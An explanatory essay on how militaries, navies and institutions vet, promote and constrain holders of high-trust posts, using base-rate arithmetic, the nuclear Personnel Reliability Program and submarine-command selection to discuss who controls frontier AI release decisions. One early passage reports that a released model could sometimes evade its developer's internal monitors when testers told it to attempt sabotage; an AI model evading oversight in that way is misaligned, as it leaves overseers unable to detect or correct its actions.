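# How militaries, churches and corporations choose people for posts of extreme trust, and what this implies for control of frontier AI

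## What vetting, contests and elections can and cannot detect

A high-trust post is one whose holder could do grave harm before anyone else could stop it. The captain of a nuclear-armed submarine holds such a post, and so, in different ways, do a pope and the head of a large bank. Over decades or centuries, armed forces, churches, companies and banking regulators have developed their own ways of choosing people for such posts. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because a few of their executives decide whether to release systems that could help someone kill many people.

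A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer tests what it can do, adds safeguards, and then decides whether to release it, to whom and on what terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns this decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation first, and the board may reverse the decision. The framework concerns "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

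Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, someone had to judge that the remaining risk was acceptable. The company had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, and for the first time it rated a model "Critical", its highest category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The company also planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

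Organisations usually combine several methods to fill high-trust posts. Screening, or vetting, means looking for reasons to exclude a candidate, such as crime, addiction, debt or deceit. Positive selection means looking for the best candidate. Organisations need both, because an officer who passes screening may still command badly, and a gifted commander may be a thief. In a promotion tournament, one form of positive selection, candidates compete over several rounds, and the best performers at each level go on to compete for fewer posts above. In an election, the members of a defined body vote based on what they know or believe about the candidates. Under continuous evaluation, someone repeats the checks after the appointment and can suspend or remove the holder.

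All these methods select who gets a post and who keeps it. An organisation can also constrain what the holder can do alone. For example, requiring a second signature on every large cheque protects the money even if the treasurer is a crook. The less an organisation can learn about people through selection, the more it needs constraints, and simple arithmetic limits how much it can learn.

### Vetting and the base rate

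Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a post and 10 of them are unfit for it. The base rate, meaning the share of all candidates who are unfit, is then 1%. A check catches 80% of the unfit and wrongly flags 10% of the fit. It therefore flags 8 of the 10 unfit candidates and 99 of the 990 fit ones, so only about 7% of the 107 people it flags are unfit. It passes the other 893, of whom 2 are unfit. The 99 fit people wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 2 unfit people wrongly passed are false negatives.

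Now suppose the 1,000 people are the existing staff of a weapons laboratory. If the managers dismiss everyone the check flags, they lose a tenth of their good people, many of whom have skills that take years to replace, and two unfit employees keep their access. If they investigate all 107 instead, more than nine-tenths of their effort goes into investigating innocent people. Either course would be ruinous if repeated every year.

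An employer with a single vacancy, by contrast, can turn away all 107 and still choose among 891 fit candidates. This is unjust to the 99 fit people rejected, but it makes the post much safer. A random draw from the original 1,000 would pick an unfit person 1 time in 100, while a random draw from the remaining 893 would do so about 1 time in 450. Harsh vetting makes sense here as long as enough good candidates remain. It is riskier for a company with four plausible successors to its chief executive, since one false positive may rule out the best of them.

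In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated how well polygraph tests would find spies in a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The council assumed greater accuracy than it thought polygraphs could achieve in practice. The result depends on where the examiners set the threshold for failing. If they set it to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, including 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it so that few loyal employees fail, only 41 people fail in total, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

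| Case | People checked | Unfit among them | Flagged (unfit / fit) | Passed (unfit / fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vacancy, 1,000 applicants | 1,000 | 10 | 8 / 99 | 2 / 891 |
| Polygraph, strict threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 8 / 1,598 | 2 / 8,392 |
| Polygraph, lenient threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 2 / 39 | 8 / 9,951 |

At the lenient threshold the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. At the strict threshold the test flags about 200 loyal people for every spy it catches, compared with about 12 fit people for every unfit one in the hiring example. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which is ten times lower among the employees.

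The National Research Council found that the base rate affects this ratio far more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. In its example, a moderately accurate test catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, a person who fails the test has an 81% chance of being a liar. Among staff, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a liar, the chance is 0.4%. People who have seen the polygraph work in police inquiries may therefore expect far too much of it for screening staff.

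Both kinds of error have done damage. Unresolved polygraph cases once left several hundred officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in effect suspended, some of them for years. The council also judged that three polygraph tests during the 15 years that Robert Hanssen, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), spied for Moscow would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable harm. Yet it encountered a widespread belief among security officials that anyone who passes the test is "cleared". When very few people are spies and most spies pass, a pass gives almost no new information about anyone, and officials who trust it may relax their other precautions.

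The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening federal employees. It accepted that the test may deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe it works. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Congress directed the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme in light of these findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expansion and abolition among the options.

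Screening may still be worthwhile for a single high-trust post. The council observed that false positives do less harm before hiring than among trained staff, and that a stricter threshold makes sense where a missed spy could do more damage. Several checks in succession can also work better than one. If a second check had the same accuracy as the first and made its errors independently, it would leave on average 0.4 unfit candidates among some 800, or 1 in 2,000. But a practised liar who charms the interviewer will probably charm the referees too, so the second check would add little. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks but found no serious research on how well the combinations work.

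Repeating a check after appointment catches people who have since changed, for instance through drink or debt. It also produces more false alarms. A yearly check that wrongly flags 10% of fit people, independently each time, would flag 41% of them at least once in five years. Screening of any kind also relies on evidence of past conduct, and a candidate who has never held great power has no record of abusing it.

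### Promotion tournaments and luck

Vetting still leaves hundreds of acceptable candidates and little reason to prefer one to another. Most large organisations then look at performance, which introduces a different error. Suppose a company has 1,000 managers, 100 of whom gamble, meaning they take large risks that either bring large gains or fail. The company promotes only managers who have had an outstanding year. Gamblers have such a year half the time, and steady managers a tenth of the time.

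| | Gamblers | Steady managers | Gamblers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After round 1 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| After round 2 | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| After round 3 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 93% |

Each round multiplies the odds that a survivor is a gambler by five, the ratio of one half to one tenth, so odds of 1 to 9 become 125 to 9 after three rounds. This happens even though nobody in this company prefers gamblers. The economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor built a fuller model in which contests for the post of chief executive favour overconfident managers in a similar way.

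The example assumes that managers never change their behavior and that luck in one year does not affect luck in the next. It also assumes that those who decide promotions look at one year at a time and cannot tell a lucky gamble from good work. Real promotions depart from each of these assumptions to some degree, and two of the departures weaken the effect considerably.

One remedy is to require a long record and count the bad years. Requiring three outstanding years in a row would give exactly the results in the table. Suppose instead that the company promotes only people with five years free of heavy losses, that gamblers lose heavily in every year that isn't outstanding, and that steady managers never do. About 3 of the 100 gamblers would pass, along with all 900 steady managers. This works for risks that go wrong often, but a gamble that fails once in twenty years leaves a clean five-year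 record 77% of the time, and in many high-trust posts the rare disaster matters most.

The other is to judge managers' decisions rather than their outcomes. An assessor asks what the manager knew at the time, what could have gone wrong and who would have borne the loss, however well things turned out. If such a review removed four of every five lucky gamblers in each round and no steady managers, the gamblers would lose their advantage and their share would stay at 10%. This review takes more work than reading results, and the assessors must understand the business well enough to recognise a bad bet that made money.

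A single vetting check has a much smaller effect. If the check catches 80% of the gamblers and wrongly flags 10% of the steady managers, gamblers still make up about three-quarters of those who pass it and all three rounds. The result is the same whether the company applies the check before the first round or after the last, because each step only multiplies the odds. A contest that strongly favours a bad trait can more than offset a fairly good screen for it.

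Luck can make results misleading even when nobody gambles. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this with two models in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains both models step by step. Each model simulates people whose skill clusters around an average, so very high skill is rare. In one, they go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely, much as an early lucky appointment can lead to better ones. In the other, random noise raises or lowers each person's performance.

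When the feedback is strong, the people with the most successes have less skill, on average, than people with somewhat fewer. The most skilled succeed nearly every time anyway, so luck adds little to their record. The moderately skilled are far more numerous, and the lucky ones among them take many of the top places. Heavy noise can have a similar result. The top performer is still the best choice where skill alone could produce an extreme performance, but the runner-up may be better where it takes luck. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that further rounds of selection may first raise and then lower the average skill of the survivors, even when skill has no connection with risk-taking.

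Evidence from real careers is divided. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive ability test they took as conscripts. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But in Finland and Norway, Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found that ability rises most steeply at the very top of the earnings scale, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The pattern in Denrell and Liu's models may therefore hold in some labour markets and not in others. Both studies measure intelligence and pay, not whether the people at the top are honest or careful.

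### Elections and shared error

Voters who have worked with a candidate for years may know things about them that aren't in any file or set of accounts. How much this improves an election depends on whether the voters judge independently. Suppose that 101 voters choose between a fit and an unfit candidate, and that each has a 60% chance of picking the fit one. If their errors are independent, the majority picks the fit candidate about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all 101 rely on the same public reputation, they are right or wrong together, and the election picks the fit candidate only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

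When a candidate has hidden misconduct so well that each voter is more likely than not to choose wrongly, adding independent voters makes the wrong result more likely. Voters who know the truth may still vote for their own advantage, choosing a lenient superior over a strict one. Elections therefore work best for judging traits that colleagues see for themselves in many situations, such as temper or diligence, and worst for detecting anything a candidate has the motive and means to hide from all of them.

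### Constraint when selection fails

Limiting what one person can do alone reduces the risk from unfit holders more than any plausible improvement in vetting. In the earlier example, 2 of the 893 applicants who passed the first check were unfit, so a single holder chosen at random has about a 1 in 450 chance of being unfit. Under a two-person rule, no one may carry out a dangerous act without a second authorised person, so an unfit holder needs an unfit partner. The 893 people can form 398,278 different pairs, and only one of those pairs has two unfit members.

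That gain depends on the second person being free to refuse. A deputy who owes the job to the first person, or who defers out of habit, adds little more than a signature. But a pair is about twice as likely as a single holder to include someone unfit, who could block an act that should go ahead.

The National Research Council favoured constraint for much the same reason. A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, had proposed changes in management and technology at the Energy Department's laboratories that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice. Such measures limit the damage a spy can do, whatever tests the spy has passed. The council welcomed any policy that made security depend less on screening.

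AI companies place different constraints on their release decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation, so a release does not require its approval. The board can reverse a decision, but this power is a constraint only if the directors learn of a danger in time, and withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires approval from both its board and a separate body of trustees in certain special cases. Whether such a requirement provides an independent check, as a two-person rule does, or only the agreement of a deferential deputy depends on who appoints the people whose approval is needed and what they can find out for themselves.

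## Nuclear weapons crews and the Personnel Reliability Program

The US armed forces both select and constrain the people who handle nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders decide who may do this work and monitor those who do it. The two-person rule requires at least two people for the most dangerous parts.

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets out the certification procedure. It applies to missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders, to many guards and mechanics, and to the people who issue keys and codes. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification if they have no access to the weapons.

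### Certification and removal

The manual divides the posts into critical and controlled. People in critical posts can help cause a launch, or have both access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it. People in controlled posts guard the weapons, or have access to them without that knowledge. Critical posts normally require a Top Secret clearance, and controlled posts a Secret clearance. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

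A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, then reads the candidate's personnel file in detail. Medical staff review the health records, including any on mental health, and examine the candidate if the records are inadequate. Everyone in the programme is subject to drug testing. People in certain command and control posts may also face random polygraph tests, despite the weaknesses the National Research Council found in them. The commander must interview each candidate personally, and not as part of a routine briefing for newcomers.

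The commander looks for people who are dependable, emotionally stable and honest, and who have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Attitude matters because a missile officer must always launch on receiving a valid order, as well as never launch without one. An officer who has scruples about carrying out a valid launch order therefore counts as unreliable, however conscientious.

Members of the programme are evaluated continuously after certification. The commander must observe each person often, on and off duty, and may consult medical, police and credit records. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability.

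When something worrying comes up, the commander can immediately suspend a person for up to three months and can extend the suspension to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior and alcohol-related incidents always lead to suspension. To remove someone altogether, which the manual calls decertification, the commander must give written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior officer then reviews the case and decides within another 15.

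Rights of appeal differ between the services. William Henderson, a former Army counterintelligence agent, compared them in a 2025 article for ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. The Army and Navy let people rebut the commander's notice in writing, and the Navy also lets its sailors and civilian staff appeal against the final decision. In the Air Force, people can only ask a higher authority to reconsider. People can return to the programme if the reason for their removal no longer exists, but only with approval from the head of their service or agency.

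Commanders have discretion over most problems, such as debts or an old conviction. Six findings leave them none and lead to removal or rejection:

- failure to complete treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder
- trafficking, growing, making or selling illegal drugs, including cannabis
- any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- the commander's loss of confidence in the person's reliability
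- loss of the security clearance

Loss of confidence is by far the broadest of these, since a commander can invoke it without a diagnosis or proven offence. This allows action on a bad feeling before anything has happened, which suits work where one missed case could be catastrophic. It also means the programme depends on the commander's judgement, and review by a senior officer is the main protection against prejudice or spite.

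### How many people lose their certification

The physician Herbert Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Defense Department's yearly figures.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
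| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the roughly 66,000 removals over the whole period. Mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable accounted for 20%, courts martial, convictions and contempt for authority for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%. Abrams attributed most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. The programme probably shrank because there were fewer weapons at fewer sites and because alarms replaced some guards.

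At the end of 2016 the programme had 10,603 members, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Much of the drop since 1990 reflects a change in who is counted. In February 2016 the Air Force moved its guards to a separate standard for people who carry firearms, which covered 36,464 people at nuclear and non-nuclear bases. Neither 10,603 nor the combined total of 47,067 is comparable with the 1990 figure, because the first leaves out these guards and the second includes people at non-nuclear bases.

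Abrams inferred from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that, on average, at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. This does not follow, because the number in post on a given day depends on how long such people serve before they are removed. At a steady 1,900 removals a year, about 950 would be in post at once if they served six months on average, and 3,800 if they served two years.

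The inference also treats everyone who lost certification as unstable. Some had only shown a poor attitude, and others must have been false positives. A yearly check that wrongly removed 1% of fit people would account for about 650 of the 1,900.

A 2016 Air Force review reconsidered 3,167 guards whom commanders had earlier removed or rejected, and found 2,628 of them, or 83%, eligible. The original decisions may still have been right, because injuries heal and the service had since dropped some grounds for rejection, such as poor job performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of guards, which gave it a motive to be lenient. Still, the review makes it hard to treat a removal as proof of lasting instability.

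The true number of unstable people in 1990 could have been well below or well above 1,900, and the count leaves out everyone commanders never caught.

### The Bangor killings

Some of the people commanders missed served at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, where 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen belonged to the programme. Abrams describes four cases there within a year, including these three. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old marine, shot himself while on guard in a tower. In July a technician from the submarine Alaska, who would have helped fire its missiles if ordered, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a reserve commander who had led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.

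The last case came in January 1990. According to the official account, Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the submarine Michigan, shot two fellow crew members dead, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed this account and claimed that he had been murdered.

All four men had been certified. In two of the cases, colleagues had seen many warning signs, but nobody told their superiors. Jelly had been talking about suicide for weeks and had stuck a threaded needle into his arms. He also said that in an earlier life he had been a soldier and had died in the Vietnam War. The Navy's investigation found that Drizpaul was known to drink heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin. In the Alaska technician's case, a review of his records reportedly found no fault in his screening, and there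 may have been no warning signs to find. Murder is so rare that even a good test for predicting it would flag mostly harmless people.

Colleagues' silence is the more useful lesson, because a commander with hundreds of subordinates has to rely on what they report about one another. A sailor who reports a friend may end the friend's career, and the crew then has to cover the friend's shifts. Commanders who are short of staff also have a reason to overlook problems. Abrams cites an official who admitted that such commanders had sometimes used mentally unstable people for short-term duties.

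Abrams had earlier proposed giving every candidate a physician's examination and standard psychological tests. France already gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain had no special screening. The US manual of 2015 still requires an examination only when the records are inadequate. Better tests might have caught Jelly, but his friends already knew more about him than most tests would have revealed.

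### The cheating scandal of 2014

Concealment had become normal at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, whereas at Bangor individual sailors had kept quiet about individual colleagues. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that investigators looking into drug possession by missile officers had found launch officers at Malmstrom sharing the answers to their monthly proficiency exams, partly by text message. The investigators eventually implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some for cheating and others for knowing and saying nothing. Nine officers in command positions lost their posts, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

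Most of the officers who cheated could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90%, but their superiors used the scores to decide promotions, so ambitious officers felt they needed 100%. This turned a screening test into a competition for promotion, which rewarded those willing to cheat.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, which looked well beyond the exams. According to GAO's summary, they found problems with leadership, morale, investment and organisation. The reliability programme had become too complex, and inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them instead of on whether their people were reliable. The services had already identified many of the faults in their own assessments, but senior leaders often didn't know the conclusions.

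The Defense Department responded by simplifying the programme to nine essential elements, making commanders solely accountable for judging fitness, and telling inspectors to spend less time on records and more on asking people how they would handle particular situations. The Air Force also set up a central office to review the files of people moving into nuclear work. Previously, these people's former commanders, who often had no nuclear experience, had reviewed the files and applied the standards too harshly or too loosely. GAO reported in 2017 that the Air Force had not yet assessed whether its new standard for guards was effective.

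### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised people wherever someone could tamper with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes. Each must understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Under the manual, commanders also may not pair two people who hold only interim certification, which is given before their background investigations are complete.

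The requirement is stricter for land-based missiles. In the system Abrams described in 1991, four officers in two separate underground capsules each had to decide to launch once the authorisation code arrived. The crew of any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to inhibit the launch.

Suppose that 2.9% of people in the programme are unreliable, which is the share removed in 1990, and that people are paired at random. Both members would then be unreliable in about 1 pair in 1,200 (0.029 × 0.029), and all four officers in two capsules would be unreliable in about 1 case in 1.4 million. These figures are not the odds of a rogue launch, because most people who lose certification do so over drugs, drink, negligence or a poor attitude, and few of them are likely to want to start a war.

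The calculation assumes that one person's reliability is independent of the other's. That may be false if the same commander misjudged both people, or if one recruited the other. If the partner of an unreliable person has a 20% chance of being unreliable too, the share of pairs in which both are unreliable rises to 0.58%, about seven times what it would be under independence. At Malmstrom, both members of a randomly chosen pair of launch officers would have been implicated in the exam cheating scandal nearly a quarter of the time. Each of those officers had a partner who was supposed to report misconduct, though cheating on an exam is far less serious than an unauthorized missile launch.

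Collusion is even harder to guard against. Abrams pointed out that the Navy's submarine missiles then had no electronic locks requiring a code from outside the submarine, so a captain and several officers acting together could have launched them without permission.

### The president's authority to launch

The two-person rule protects against a launch that the president has not ordered, but not against a reckless order from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons and that military advisers must transmit and carry out the order. According to the 2020 edition, the president may consult them but does not need their agreement or that of Congress.

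The people who handle the codes and pass on the order hold critical posts and need certification, but the president doesn't need it because the reliability programme covers only the Defense Department. A president could keep the authority to launch despite a drinking problem or heavy debts, although a missile officer might lose the job over either.

Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, raised this gap in 1973. While training to command a missile crew, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. Hering said that he would carry out a lawful order but wanted to know what checks existed at the top. The Air Force replied that a launch officer did not need to know this, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

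The Air Force had serious reasons for its position. An enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate if each crew judged the president's state of mind for itself. A crew deep underground also has almost no evidence to judge by. These reasons show only that a launch officer is the wrong person to check the president, not that there should be no check at all.

Defenders of the present system argue that elections take the place of vetting. Voters watch the candidates for many months and decide whom to trust with the weapons. If doctors or security officials could disqualify the winner, unelected people could veto the voters' choice, and a faction might gain control of that veto. Defenders also argue that if a launch required a second person's consent, that person might be out of reach. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, leaving the president only minutes to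 decide.

The argument about a veto is a strong one against screening presidents, but voters are a poor substitute for a commander who reads the files. Voters cannot demand medical records, and they are also voting on taxes and many other issues. Most of them rely on the same public image of a candidate, so their errors are not independent. Elections also do not evaluate a president continuously. A president may decline mentally in the second year of a term, and removal through impeachment or the 25th Amendment would take far longer than a launch.

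More importantly, a country can accept whoever wins an election and still not let that person act alone in ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In 2018 Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed requiring the defense secretary to confirm that any order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. The president appoints both and can dismiss them, so neither would be fully independent, but the president would still need their agreement. The shortage of time is a much weaker objection when no enemy missile is on its way.

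Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2017. When asked what would happen if a commander refused and the president insisted, he said he did not know.

The issue became more pressing in 2026, after the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February. In April a retired CIA analyst claimed that the top US general had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. The claim remains unproven, and IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* noted that such a refusal would conflict with established procedure. In May the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president had many of the psychological traits that may lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. No official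 body is responsible for checking such a concern about a president, as a commander is for a missile officer.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill before Congress, would require a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. The president could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. Senator Edward Markey, a sponsor of the bill, also drafted an amendment in 2025 stating that a first strike without such a declaration would violate the Constitution (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The bill has no Republican cosponsors in either chamber, according to Resistbot's undated petition *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*. On 30 October 2026, Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported a new appeal to lawmakers, but the president's sole authority remained in place.

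## How navies choose nuclear submarine captains

The Personnel Reliability Program excludes people who seem unfit to handle nuclear weapons, but passing it does not show that someone would be a good submarine captain. A captain on a secret patrol keeps radio silence and cannot ask anyone ashore for guidance. The captain is also responsible for a nuclear reactor, more than a hundred lives and, on some submarines, nuclear missiles.

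The US Navy and Britain's Royal Navy developed very different ways of choosing nuclear submarine captains. For about three decades, one American admiral personally interviewed every officer who applied to join the nuclear fleet, usually at the start of a career. The Royal Navy tests officers with ten or more years' experience by putting them in charge of a submarine while warships hunt it, and a former captain decides who passes.

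### Rickover's interviews

Hyman Rickover, an engineer, created the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and ran it until 1982. No officer could command a nuclear-powered ship unless Rickover had accepted him for training, as Duncan explains in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an official history. By January 1982 the programme had trained more than 8,400 officers. Rickover interviewed more candidates than that, because he also interviewed those he turned down.

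A former deputy manager on Rickover's staff described the procedure in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. The Navy's personnel bureau nominated candidates, who normally came from the top half of their Naval Academy class or had a similar record elsewhere. Three senior members of Rickover's staff then each questioned the candidate separately for about 20 minutes. They wanted people who could reason as well as memorise, worked hard and intended to stay in the Navy. Each interviewer had to write an assessment before comparing notes, so that no one's first impression could sway the others.

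Rickover read the three assessments and then interviewed the candidate himself, with another officer in the room. According to Duncan, he wanted to know whether the candidate could grasp an unexpected situation, think quickly and answer a question directly. He might ask about grades or hobbies, or whether the candidate was engaged and who had proposed. Candidates who bluffed did badly. "No excuse, sir" was a bad answer to a question about poor grades because it explained nothing, and frankly admitting laziness would have been better. When candidates defended an illogical answer, Rickover sent them to another room to think again, and a few went through three or four sessions.

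One candidate recalled in Positively Naperville's *Nuclear Notes* (2026) that Rickover asked him about a C in a physics course. He made excuses, then admitted under further questioning that he had not worked hard enough. He was told to get out, but an officer later told him he had passed. SABDA's *Rickovers Interviews* retells a story from the autobiography of Jimmy Carter, the future president, who told Rickover that he had come 59th in a class of 820. Rickover asked whether he had done his best, and Carter admitted that he had not always done so. According to Business Insider's *This Legendary Admiral Had A Ruthless Approach To Job Interviews*, Rickover also sat candidates in chairs with shortened front legs, with the sun in their eyes, to see whether they could keep their wits while sliding forward.

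Accepted officers spent six months at nuclear power school and six more running a working reactor on land, and about 10% failed. After two or three years at sea, they took an examination to qualify as a ship's chief engineer and faced Rickover again. Before taking command, they spent three more months studying at his headquarters.

### The dispute over the interviews

Rickover knew the work as well as anyone, and he had strong reasons to choose carefully. If a bad choice had led to a serious reactor accident, his many enemies would have had a reason to remove him, and the programme might have ended. He also seems to have resisted favouritism. The deputy manager once interviewed the son of a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, to which Rickover reported, and did not tell Rickover about the connection until Rickover had approved the young man on his merits.

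The interviews sometimes uncovered things the files had missed. Three of Rickover's staff approved an officer who seemed devoted to the Navy, but Rickover then found that he spent his weekends selling stocks and bonds. In another case, the personnel bureau nominated an aviator with outstanding reports as second-in-command of a nuclear aircraft carrier. All three staff interviewers found him dull and poorly qualified, and he had never been certified to take charge of a ship's bridge. The deputy manager telephoned the captain who had rated him "outstanding", and the captain admitted that he had seen little of the aviator and had not been impressed. He had assumed the Navy would not have given a weak officer such a post, and he had not wanted to spoil a good record.

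The fleet's safety record is the best-known argument for Rickover's methods. By the time he left, US naval reactors had run for more than 2,300 reactor-years without an accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed the public. This is weak evidence for the interviews alone, because Rickover also controlled the reactors' design, the training of their crews and the inspection of the shipyards. Reactor safety is also only one part of submarine safety. The nuclear submarine Thresher was lost at sea, and the inquiry could not establish the immediate cause.

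The strongest criticism comes from a submariner who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s and admired what he built. In the foreword to Duncan's own book, he describes the interviews as a way for Rickover to assert his dominance from the start. He writes that nuclear engineering hardly came up, that candidates had been secretly coached a good deal, and that the people Rickover rejected were as capable as those he accepted. If he is right, the grades and the staff interviews did nearly all the useful selecting. Rickover did approve most candidates whom the staff agreed on, which is consistent with this view.

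Harsh interviews may also select for willingness to put up with a harsh superior. A captain needs to stay calm under attack, but an officer who accepts humiliation from an admiral may not tell the admiral when he is wrong. The deputy manager argued that Rickover valued independence, citing a young officer who turned down the programme because he wanted to study in Switzerland. A few days later the officer changed his mind and asked to join. Rickover threw him out, then accepted him two days later. One story cannot show how many independent-minded people Rickover rejected or put off. A submariner he rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine.

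### The Perisher course

The Royal Navy's Submarine Command Course dates from 1917. Its nickname, Perisher, comes from "Periscope School". The course lasts about five months and usually has four to six students, all officers in their late twenties or early thirties. Those who pass normally become a submarine's second-in-command and later compete for a command of their own (Royal Navy, 2022).

Much of the course takes place in classrooms and simulators ashore. A former submarine captain known as Teacher runs it with a small staff, according to the Royal Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders put to the test aboard HMS Artful* (2021). The students then go to sea and take turns as captain, while the submarine's real captain remains responsible for its safety. The historian Peter Hennessy watched parts of the 2012 and 2013 courses and described them in *The Franchise of the Deep* (2015).

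In an early phase at sea, several warships charge at the submarine. The student takes brief looks through the periscope and calculates in their head when to dive. A frigate at 30 knots covers about 1,000 yards a minute, and the submarine needs a minute to reach a safe depth, so a student who sees the frigate 1,500 yards away has about 30 seconds to order the dive.

The submarine later moves into shallow water off Scotland, where it often cannot dive under a ship. The students must photograph a harbour or pretend to lay mines while frigates and helicopters hunt them. If the hunters cannot find the submarine, Teacher may give away its position with a smoke grenade. The 2013 students had not slept for more than four hours at a stretch in three and a half weeks. In about 15 minutes on the last afternoon, one of them, Louis Bull, had to deal with a simulated steam leak, an enemy submarine, a burst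 hydraulic pipe, an electrical failure and a fire, but he still got the photographs he had been sent for.

A single mistake does not decide whether a candidate passes. In 2012 Sam Owen, working without satellite navigation, took the submarine up a narrowing underwater canyon until the real captain, who did have satellite navigation, called off the approach. Owen passed, though he said afterwards that he should have trusted his instinct and given up ten minutes earlier. Neil Botting also passed, despite hesitating for so long that a visiting senior officer handed him a raw steak and told him to decide. Andy Reeves carried out a mock minelaying well and impressed Hennessy with his candour, but he failed and left the submarine on the second-last day.

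Teacher's decision is final, and The National Interest's *The Royal Navy's Perisher Submarine Training is The Best In the World* reports that students get no appeal or second attempt. Those who fail leave by boat with their belongings and a bottle of whisky. Naval Today's *Perisher Tests Future Submarine Officers on HMS Torbay* states that they can never serve on submarines again, while Forces News' *'Perisher'* calls this only "unlikely" to happen. One senior officer told Hennessy that failure is irrecoverable because it happens in front of the crew. If Teacher wrongly fails a student, the Navy loses a fit officer with a decade or more of experience and has no later test to correct the error.

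Reported pass rates vary widely:

- The Royal Navy (2020) put the share at typically fewer than half.
- The National Interest gave a figure of just over half.
- Naval Today gave 70%.
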